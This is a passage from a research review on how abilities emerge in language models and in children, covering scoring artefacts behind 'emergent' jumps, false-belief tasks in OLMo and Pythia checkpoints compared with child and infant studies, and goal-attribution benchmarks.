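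A researcher can look for overlapping strategies in a model's distribution of answers. Siegler noted that children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition tend to make errors such as 28 or 36, because they add one four too few or too many. With a model, a researcher can choose questions on which an old and a new strategy lead to different answers, and record the probability of each answer at every checkpoint. If the old answer's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 while the new one's rises from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.7, the strategies may overlap. However, a model with a single strategy could produce the same pattern if it were uncertain between the two answers. The evidence for overlap is stronger if each strategy also predicts which other questions the model gets wrong.

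*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used this approach with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It compared their predictions on artificial sequences with those of four known strategies, two based on memorising the training sources and two on generalising. At each point in training, one of the four described the predictions well, which looks more like one strategy replacing another than like overlapping waves. By contrast, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that strategies can compete with and help each other, so that one appears for a while and then gives way to another. When a score falls, researchers should therefore check whether the model has changed its strategy before concluding that it has lost an ability.

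### How scoring can create a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. The paper began a long dispute that is mostly about model size, though much of it also applies to changes during training.

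In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, then

probability of a correct answer = *p*⁵

| Probability of getting each token right | Probability of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
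|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as *p* rises, but the share of correct answers stays close to zero and then climbs steeply. Small tests can also mislead. A model at the level in the first row would get only about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

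Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each answer correct, the improvement was smooth. Using more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the correct option had the highest probability and none otherwise.

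This is strong evidence that a jump in accuracy alone does not show a sudden change inside a model. But partial credit can also mislead, since a model may get several digits of a sum right without knowing how to carry. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that tokens are not really independent.

### Evidence for real transitions

Some changes are still sudden when the scoring is continuous. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They tracked its attention, or which other words it drew on as it processed each word. In all three runs, parts of the network abruptly began to draw on grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests", and the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical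 sentences from ungrammatical ones.

To locate each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest upward bend in the curve. For a score *f* and an interval Δ, this is the step *t* that gives the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

If the scores at three successive checkpoints are 52, 53 and 70, the formula gives the middle one a value of 17 − 1 = 16, the second rise minus the first. It picks out a sharpest bend in any curve, even a nearly smooth or noisy one, so finding one does not prove a sudden change. The stronger evidence is that the bends were large, came at similar points in each run, and remained when the researchers used continuous scores and replaced training steps with the overall size of the parameters.

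Chen and colleagues then added a penalty during training that discouraged this pattern of attention. The grammatical abilities that normally followed did not develop, which suggests that they depended on the pattern. This is better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' activations become more similar to human brain activity before their test scores improve, but that does not show that one change causes the other.

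Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly agree with both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small networks on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. If that share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, a typical run changes from failure to success, even though the probability of success has risen only moderately. A plot with one run per size showed a jump for some seeds but not for others.

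The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the penalty for the worst token in each answer. But they compared runs with different sizes and training data, so their results do not show whether a single model changes suddenly as it trains.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. The 2025 survey concludes that continuous scores remove some jumps but leave others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some studies call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The paper also mentions the argument that larger models have only become better at using examples and following instructions in a prompt, in which case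 the jump would reflect task demands.

Models can also pass through the same phases at different times. Michaelov and colleagues studied more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three kinds of architecture. They used three things to predict the log probability that each model gave to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar it is in meaning to its context. In every model, the influence of word frequency first rose sharply, then declined as the preceding words became more important, after which the changes slowed. But this pattern describes predictions of ordinary words in general, so a particular ability could still appear suddenly within any phase.

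### When the same test measures different things

A curve shows how an ability develops only if the test measures that ability at every point on the curve. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. It means that subjects with the same level of ability should have the same expected score, whatever their age. A written arithmetic problem can fail this requirement if it mostly tests reading in six-year-olds and arithmetic in ten-year-olds.

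A language-model test can measure different things at different points in training. When word frequency had its greatest influence, the three simple measures used by Michaelov and colleagues explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log probabilities. In a story about a book hidden in either a box or a basket, an early checkpoint may prefer "box" just because the word is more common, whereas a later one may use the story. Researchers tracking false-belief scores through training therefore need to also tell the story with the locations swapped and average the two results. A preference based only on frequency would give log-odds for the correct location of, say, +1 in one version and −1 in the other, which average to zero.

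On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, learning the test's format can look like learning its subject. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and exam questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the models did not answer in the required form. At 10 per cent, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25 per cent or above. A rise from 0 to 25 per cent therefore shows only that the model has learned to pick an option.

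This weakens the evidence that models suddenly gain knowledge at a certain loss, because MMLU was one of the two exams in that study. The study also found the turning point in the probability of the correct option, but learning the format could raise that probability too.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. In the Pythia models, agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy had only begun to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs shared the same wrong default answer. To detect such problems, researchers can test at each checkpoint whether the same items remain relatively hard and how well word frequency predicts the answers. It would also help to test the answer format separately, with questions that need no other knowledge.

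### What researchers can do with closed models

Outsiders can test only the released versions of most commercial models. If one version fails a test and the next passes, the ability appeared somewhere between them, but two results aren't enough to tell whether it appeared gradually or suddenly. Each release also usually comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

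Researchers can prepare for better comparisons by keeping a private set of questions, giving it to every version of a model under the same conditions and saving the full outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's answers because they had collected them. For most of the other closed model families in the dispute, they had access to neither the models nor their outputs, so they relied on published results. When a company does not provide probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question 100 times and estimate each answer's probability from how often it appears, with a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points.

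The questions need a wide range of difficulty, or later versions will all score near the top. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for AI research and development (quoted in Ashoff and Rodu, 2026, *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*). Once a model saturates a test, a flat curve shows only that the test has no harder questions.

When a company offers several sizes of a model from the same generation, comparing them avoids some of the differences between releases. Open models can help separate the effects of the remaining differences. Crystal and Amber, for example, have the same number of parameters but were trained on very different mixtures of code and ordinary text. OLMo's checkpoints include later training stages, so researchers can test the effects of pretraining and post-training separately. If post-training alone produces a jump in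 an open model's ability, a similar jump between two commercial releases is weak evidence that the newer model gained the ability in pretraining.

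## Tracking when a model begins to attribute beliefs

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. This is a false-belief task, because the child must expect Maxi to act on a belief that the child knows is wrong.

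The task needs a false belief because if the chocolate had stayed in the blue cupboard, a child could point there just by knowing where it was, without attributing a belief to anyone. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, traces the design to a debate that followed a 1978 study of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

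### When children pass

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds in the original study pointed to the blue cupboard, while 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds did. In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled many later studies and found a more gradual change. According to Zimmer's summary of their results, fewer than 20 per cent of children aged two and a half answered correctly, about half of those aged three and a half did, and scores kept rising with age.

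In 1987, Perner and colleagues tried a simpler task, in which they showed children a Smarties box that turned out to contain a pencil and asked what a friend who had not looked inside would think was in it. Three-year-olds still found this difficult, so the researchers concluded that they lacked the concept of a false belief. However, children who pass such tasks also tend to have better language skills and executive functions, which people use to plan and hold back a response. A child who knows where the chocolate is has to resist pointing to it, so some three-year-olds may fail because of the demands of the task.

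### Looking versions for infants

If the demands of answering are the problem, younger children might pass a version that only records where they look. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Perner found that many children aged from three to four and a half looked towards the correct place, but more than half of them gave the wrong answer when asked. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds using violation of expectation. After a toy moved without an actor seeing it, the infants looked longer when she reached for its new place than when she reached for the place where she had left it.

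Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked toward the place where an actor with a false belief was about to reach. Their study had only 20 infants. Critics proposed that infants in such experiments might follow the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing beliefs.

The looking results have also been hard to repeat. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce Southgate's result twice, with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original authors, tested 160 children with the original films. Only about half of the children looked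 to the right place even when they did not need to consider the actor's beliefs. The method did not reliably get children to anticipate the actor's actions, so the study leaves open whether they could have anticipated an action based on a false belief.

Kaltefleiter (2022) used a related looking task with the same 185 children at the ages of two, three and four. The children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in the other, so their combined score was no better than chance at any age. Zimmer also cites Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy, who reviewed published and unpublished studies and found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

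ManyBabies 2, an international project with 47 laboratories, started with a simpler question, whether toddlers distinguish between someone who knows where something is and someone who does not. Toddlers and adults watched an animated chase in which the character being chased ran through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In the test films, this character hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either saw all of this or missed it, and then entered the tunnel. The film froze for four seconds while the researchers recorded which exit the viewer looked at.

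Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report that the 703 adults looked differently depending on what the chaser had seen, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Toddlers in a pilot study could follow the chase, since 68 per cent of their first looks went to the correct exit when the chaser knew where to go. But the test films were more complicated, and toddlers may simply look towards the hidden character. The result is therefore weak evidence that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance, though it does not support the claim that they attribute false beliefs.

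Comparisons with AI can therefore use fairly secure ages for when children pass the spoken task, but nobody has established an age at which infants pass a looking version. Larger samples may not be enough to establish one. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from ten years of ManyBabies projects that the methods used with infants have limitations that testing more babies cannot fix.

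### The first claims about language models

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. He based this on their results in 40 specially made false-belief tasks. Within weeks Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that small changes to such tasks made a model fail. In one task, a character reads a label that wrongly describes what is in a bag. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see inside, the model still predicted that she would believe the label.

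Ullman's results suggested that the model had learned how such stories usually go. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that the largest commercial models did about as well as adults on several tests of theory of mind. They found that adults sometimes failed altered stories too, so anyone who gives such stories to a model should also give them to people.

Later researchers automated the search for stories that models get wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes a program by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that varies who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. On the stories the program selected as hardest, GPT-4o got 9 per cent right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. Scores on stories chosen for their difficulty show that a model has weaknesses, but reveal little about how often it would fail on ordinary stories.

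### How newer models do

The classic stories are now too easy for leading models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 46 psychological tasks. The best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent overall. On the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, the 22 models averaged 90 to 100 per cent accuracy on many questions. They did far worse on questions about what another person can see, with a median of about 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 had itself generated many of the questions, though people checked them and revised or removed faulty ones.

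Winnie Street and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched adults on harder questions, which involve what one person thinks about another person's thoughts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result does not show the limit of current models.

Interactive tests are harder because the model has to use what it knows about others. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed several AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent might have to tell a partner about something the partner could not have seen. At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what another agent knew.

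None of the seven models completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3 per cent of its attempts but passed the questions about others' knowledge 44.2 per cent of the time. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably act on it.

Their results on the standard tasks make this less clear. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both measures, and Gemini Pro did better at the tasks (39.2 per cent) than at the questions (27.5 per cent). The gap on the hard tasks may come partly from how the researchers made them. An AI system wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set 90 per cent of the examples were tasks that models had failed to complete. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, whether or not they can answer the questions. The researchers did remove any task that agents failed even with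 all the private information, so trouble with finding and moving objects is unlikely to explain the failures. Stronger models released since then may do better.

Neither the saturated tests nor the interactive ones show how the ability develops. To study that, researchers need a model that has not yet mastered the task and has public checkpoints. Three studies from 2026 use such models, all with the same set of stories.

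### The 192 stories

The set has 12 scenarios. In one, Ed comes home and puts his keys in the hall, and later Seana moves them to the study. Each scenario has 16 versions, because the stories vary in four ways with two options each:

- Ed either sees Seana move the keys (true belief) or does not (false belief).
- The last sentence is either "Ed goes to get the keys from the" or "Ed thinks the keys are in the".
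- Either the hall or the study comes first in the story.
- Either the hall or the study is the last place the story mentions.

Each version mentions both places twice, so a model that picks the place mentioned first or most recently will be right in half of the stories. The true-belief versions serve as the control because Ed sees the move, which changes the correct answer from the hall to the study. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two places instead of asking it a question.

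Kouwenhoven and colleagues also searched for the stories in the OLMo models' public training data. A web archive used in training contained pages linked to the stories, but not the stories themselves. The models were therefore probably not trained on these stories, though they would have been trained on many others with similar plots.

Trott and colleagues gave the stories to 41 fully trained models and compared the results with those of 613 people, who had each completed one story. In 14 of the models (34 per cent), the log-odds differed significantly depending on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The models were right 56.4 per cent of the time on average and the best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size. The most accurate model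 was OLMo 2 13B, whose checkpoints are public.

### Reading the scores of OLMo 2

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report false-belief and true-belief scores separately for the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of pretraining. When the last sentence was "Ed goes to get the keys from the", the 7-billion-parameter model was right in 4 per cent of the false-belief stories and 100 per cent of the true-belief stories. There were 48 stories of each kind, so the model named the object's real location in 94 of 96 stories, almost regardless of what the character had seen. Averaging the two scores would hide this consistent pattern, because the result, 52 per cent, looks like guessing.

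High scores can be misleading too. After "thinks", the 13-billion model was right in 94 per cent of the false-belief stories, a higher rate than the 86 per cent that six- to nine-year-olds reached with Maxi. But the model was right in only 19 per cent of the true-belief stories, because it usually named the original location there as well. To see how much a character's knowledge matters to a model, it helps to convert the scores into the share of stories in which the model named the original location:

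| Model | Ending | False belief | True belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| OLMo 2 13B | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

A perfect subject would have 100 per cent in the first column, 0 per cent in the second and a difference of 100 points. A subject that ignores what the character saw would have a difference of zero, whichever location it prefers. The 13-billion-parameter model scored much higher on false beliefs with "thinks" than with "goes to get", but the character's knowledge affected its answers much less with "thinks". The smallest differences mean little, since 4 points is only two stories out of 48.

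Trott and colleagues found that the same difference was larger in people than in any model they tested. People's accuracy of 82.7 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 65 points if the two kinds of story are equally common. The largest OLMo 2 model in the table reaches 46 points, averaged over both endings.

### When the scores change in training

To find out when these differences appeared, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 evenly spaced checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, and every available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model. They compared the false-belief task with BLiMP, a grammar test in which the model should give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. According to the paper's main text, OLMo 2 scored above 80 per cent on BLiMP after 0.05 per cent of its training tokens. It did better than chance on the false-belief task only after 12.5 per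 cent, which the paper describes as about 25 times longer.

Those figures are inconsistent, because 12.5 is 250 times 0.05. The paper's appendix gives 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for false beliefs, which is at least 12 times as many. The 0.05 may be a misprint for 0.5, which would make the ratio 25. In that case, grammar would have taken about 20 billion of the 7-billion model's 3.9 trillion tokens, close to the appendix's figure. By any of these figures, the false-belief score took at least ten times as much training as grammar to rise above chance.

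The score combines both kinds of story, so it rises above chance once the model names the original location more often for characters with false beliefs than for those with true ones. The later date therefore does not mean that the model had begun to get false-belief stories right. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these stories fluctuated and got worse during training. The model had still not passed by the end of training by the standard used for children, who have to point to the place where Maxi left the chocolate.

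Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with the older Pythia models to separate the effects of size and training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and stayed around chance, even the one with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens and also failed to improve. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the first stage of pretraining. This suggests that a model needs both size and extensive training to improve, though the two families also learned from different text.

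Late in that stage, the 13-billion-parameter model changed abruptly. Its accuracy rose on false-belief stories ending in "goes to get" and fell on true-belief stories ending in "thinks". In both cases the model was naming the original location more often, so part of the apparent progress was a general shift towards that answer. The change may also have been less abrupt than it looks, because Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints that were spaced further apart as training went on.

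Post-training then improved the 13-billion model's results on false-belief stories ending in "goes to get", where it had been weak, and hardly changed its results with "thinks". The researchers measured probabilities, so better instruction-following is unlikely to explain the improvement. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families and found that versions trained to follow instructions did better on these stories than the pretrained versions, while versions trained to reason at length did worse, even though their overall accuracy was higher.

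### The effect of "thinks"

All 17 models showed the pattern in the table, in which the word "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief ones. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones, the reverse of young children, who find true beliefs easier.

This probably comes from how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes that Alex is wrong. A model trained on such text can learn to predict a false belief after "thinks", regardless of the rest of the story.

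Trott and colleagues found that people also named the original location more often after "thinks", by an amount near the middle of the range for the models. Some of the models' errors on true-belief stories may therefore reflect a normal understanding of an oddly worded sentence. Adults also seem to find the true-belief versions of these stories slightly harder, so it would be unreasonable to require, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose, that a model do equally well with true and false beliefs before crediting it with any ability to attribute beliefs.

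Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the effect of the verb by changing the activations of the post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. They took pairs of stories that differed only in the ending and subtracted the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks". They called the difference a think vector, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations for other stories. For each scenario, they built the vector from the other 11 so that it could not carry information about the story they were testing.

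Adding the vector to stories ending in "goes to get" made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as if the story had ended in "thinks". Subtracting it from stories that did end in "thinks" had the opposite effect. The changes were largest in layers 10 to 12. However, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" also lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the addition was redundant and disrupted the model.

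The experiment shows that the model's associations with "thinks" can change its answer even when the events of the story stay the same. A researcher who tested only false-belief stories would have mistaken the vector's effect for an improvement in the model's understanding of beliefs.

### Tracking the facts of the story

To work out what Ed believes, a reader has to know where the keys were, where they went and who moved them. Psychologists call this mental picture of a story's people, places and events a situation model. Rivière and colleagues tested for it by adding one of four unfinished sentences to each of the 192 stories. Depending on the sentence, the correct ending was the object's location at the start, its location at the end, the person who had put it in the first location or the person who had moved it to the second.

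The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to complete the sentences about location before it improved on false beliefs, and it was more accurate on the location sentences. This order is expected if tracking beliefs depends on tracking facts, but the order alone does not show that one made the other possible. Using both questions also controls for a model that always gives the same place, since it would get one right and the other wrong.

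The questions about people gave a different result. The model usually identified the second character as the one who had moved the object, but it also tended to name that character when asked who had originally placed it. This bias lasted throughout pretraining, and rewording the questions did not remove it. The model's correct answers about the move are therefore weak evidence that it tracked who had done what, since always naming the second character would produce the same score.

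Rivière and colleagues then changed the final sentence of the original stories to ask about the second character. In their example, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge, so she always knows where it is. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. It was also more likely to choose the garage if David, the other character, had missed the move, which shows that his false belief had affected the model's prediction about Marta.

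This is a serious error for a model that was the most accurate of the 41 on the standard questions. Someone who understood why David was wrong would know that Marta was right, because she moved the wine herself. The model seems to respond to signs of a false belief in the story without reliably connecting the belief to the person who holds it.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

A photograph, like a belief, can be out of date. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik showed children a photograph of an object that had since moved, and asked where the object was in the picture. This task requires the child to keep an old state of the world apart from the present one without thinking about anyone's beliefs. In adults, the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the brain, responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence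 that some brain mechanisms are specialised for thinking about minds.

Sahin and colleagues looked for similar specialisation in two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. They used stories about beliefs, matching stories about photographs, and short Python programs. A Python program can copy a list, and the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, just as someone who missed a change keeps their old belief. A program can also give the same list a second name, in which case both names show the new values.

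The researchers ran a model on two versions of a prompt and transferred the output of one attention head at a time from the first run to the second. Attention heads are the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words. One group of heads, in the middle to later layers, affected whether the model treated the belief, photograph or copy as out of date. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer.

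In Qwen, largely the same heads detected a mismatch in all three kinds of prompt. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code. The researchers then calculated how these heads' outputs changed when a photograph was out of date, and added that change while the model read a story about a character with a true or false belief. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than the corresponding change from belief stories did (23.2 against 20.9 on the model's internal scale). The change from code had about three-quarters of the effect of the change from belief stories. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On code prompts, the change from belief stories had only 36 per cent of the effect of the change from code.

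The models therefore seem to solve these stories largely with a general method for comparing an old record with the present state of the world. They probably have not just memorised the plot of the Maxi story, because they use the same method on Python programs, which have no plot. Success on the task is also poor evidence of an ability specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues used simple stories from only three scenarios, and they do not rule out additional mechanisms that deal only with beliefs. They also tested only finished models, so it is unknown when in training the shared mechanism appears.

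### Partial ability, learned pattern or both

The results best fit a mixture in which a real but limited sensitivity to what characters have seen competes with learned associations about how such stories and sentences usually continue. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers clearly depend on whether the character saw the move, with a difference of 58 points when the story ends in "goes to get", so it has learned more than that characters in stories like these look in the original place. But OLMo 2 also named the original location in 65 per cent of true-belief stories just because they ended in "thinks", and it gave Marta a belief that only David could hold. A model that reliably worked out what each character knew would not make these errors.

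Even the sensitivity could arise without representing beliefs. Many of the stories say outright that a character "watches" the move or "doesn't see" it, so a model could associate "watches" with the new location and "doesn't see" with the original one. An infant might likewise follow the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing what they believe.

The stories could be changed to test this. Ed might miss the move but get a message about it from Seana, so that "doesn't see" no longer leads to the right answer. Or he might watch the move and later be told, falsely, that someone has put the keys back. Sahin and colleagues say they have not yet tested this kind of repeated updating.

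Researchers could give these stories to a series of OLMo checkpoints, along with the photograph versions and the questions about who did what. If the scores for beliefs and photographs rose together, the model would probably be acquiring a general ability to track outdated information. A later rise in the belief scores alone, with both endings and for both characters, would be better evidence that the model had begun attributing beliefs to people.

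## Measuring agency: recognising others' goals and pursuing one's own

A reader can predict that Ed will look for his keys in the hall only by knowing that he wants them and thinks they are there. Recognising that others act towards goals, as the reader does here, is one of two abilities that researchers call agency. The other is acting towards goals of one's own. The two need separate tests because a subject may have either without the other. A video model might learn to anticipate where a character is heading although it never acts itself, and a program can win a maze game without being able to interpret what other players want.

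### Recognising others' goals

Many tests of goal attribution, the expectation that another agent is acting towards a goal, build on Amanda Woodward's 1998 study, in which infants connected a hand's reach more with the object than with its location. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023) cites evidence that infants of five to ten months can infer the goal of a direct reach. But when someone opens a box to get the toy inside, these infants tend to treat opening the box as the goal, whereas toddlers and older infants infer that the person wants the toy.

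*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns findings like these into short films for testing both infants and machines. The films show a grid from above, in which agents drawn as simple shapes, without eyes or limbs, move around obstacles and towards objects. Each test begins with eight familiarisation films in which the agent behaves consistently. Two test films follow, one expected and one unexpected, as in other violation-of-expectation studies. The unexpected film looks more like the familiarisation films, so an observer that responds only to appearances should be more surprised by the expected one.

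In 2023, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, compared 11-month-olds with three neural networks on the same films. They collected 288 responses from infants, between 47 and 49 for each of six tasks:

| Task | Film that should be more surprising | Infants' looking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The objects swap places, and the agent goes to the one it used to ignore | Longer, as predicted (p = 0.049) |
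| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, and not a new one, goes to the object that the familiar agent used to ignore | Somewhat longer for the new agent (p = 0.071) |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the other object although nothing blocks its usual one | No difference (p = 0.891) |
| Efficient agent | An agent that used to take the shortest path around obstacles makes a needless detour | Longer, as predicted (p = 0.008) |
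| Inefficient agent | Neither, because this agent always made needless detours | No significant difference (p = 0.119) |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No difference (p = 0.853) |

The results support a narrower conclusion than that of Stojnic and colleagues, who say that infants have a comprehensive understanding of agents as rational and goal-directed. Infants looked longer at the predicted film in two of the five tasks where a difference was expected. One of those results only just reached significance, though it agrees with Woodward's study and with a pilot. The infants also did not clearly distinguish efficient agents from inefficient ones, because their responses to the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.484).

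Some of the failures may come from the films, because the key was an unfamiliar tool that infants had no chance to try. The 21 infants whose looking fell by half during familiarisation did look longer when the agent went to the useless key (7.1 seconds, against 5.3 when it went straight to its goal). The other 27 looked longer when the agent went straight to its goal (10.0 seconds, against 8.8). Stojnic and colleagues found this difference only after looking at the data, so it still has to be confirmed in a new experiment.

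A model with a perfect score on the benchmark would not resemble an 11-month-old, because it would show different levels of surprise at several films that infants treated alike. Researchers who use the benchmark should report both how often a model gives the designers' answer and how closely its pattern of surprise matches the infants'.

Two of the three networks learned to predict an agent's next move from examples, and the third learned to predict video frames. All three trained on thousands of films of agents behaving normally in the same kind of grid. Stojnic and colleagues took the highest prediction error in each test film as the network's surprise and averaged the results over four runs. In the goal-directed task, the networks' surprise was higher when the agent followed its usual object to a new place, the opposite of the infants' response. The video network failed the simpler tests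 of goals, so despite its apparent success when a barrier blocked the usual object, it may only have learned that barriers block objects and that agents move to objects.

The familiarisation films fit either expectation. By Bayes' rule,

P(object | films) / P(place | films) = [P(films | object) / P(films | place)] × [P(object) / P(place)]

where "object" means that the agent wants a particular object and "place" that it wants to reach a particular spot. The agent goes to the same object in roughly the same spot eight times, so the films are about equally probable under both explanations, and the first ratio on the right is close to 1. An observer's expectation at the test therefore depends mostly on which explanation it favoured beforehand. Infants favoured the object and the networks favoured the place.

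Researchers later built a Bayesian model for the benchmark. Models of this kind have a built-in assumption that agents plan more or less rationally, and they infer the goal that best explains an agent's path. Success would show that these assumptions are enough for the tasks, but not that a network can learn them from video. The networks in the 2023 comparison were trained only on simple videos of the grid, so their results are a poor guide to how current video models or language-model agents would perform.

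### Discovering control over a mobile

A subject's own agency is harder to test, because a movement that has an effect may not be aimed at that effect. Rovee-Collier's mobile experiments showed that infants can learn to kick more, but not that they know they are making the mobile move. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) examined infants' movements from moment to moment for signs that they had discovered this.

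Sloan and Kelso (2022), in *On the emergence of agency*, the preprint of the study, describe 16 infants who were about 100 days old on average. Cameras recorded the positions of markers on the infants and the mobile 100 times a second, through four phases:

1. The mobile hangs still for two minutes.
2. The experimenter makes it turn for two minutes, regardless of what the infant does.
3. For up to six minutes, ribbons connect one foot to a sensor, and larger, more forceful kicks make the mobile turn faster.
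4. The experimenter detaches the ribbons, and the mobile hangs still for two more minutes.

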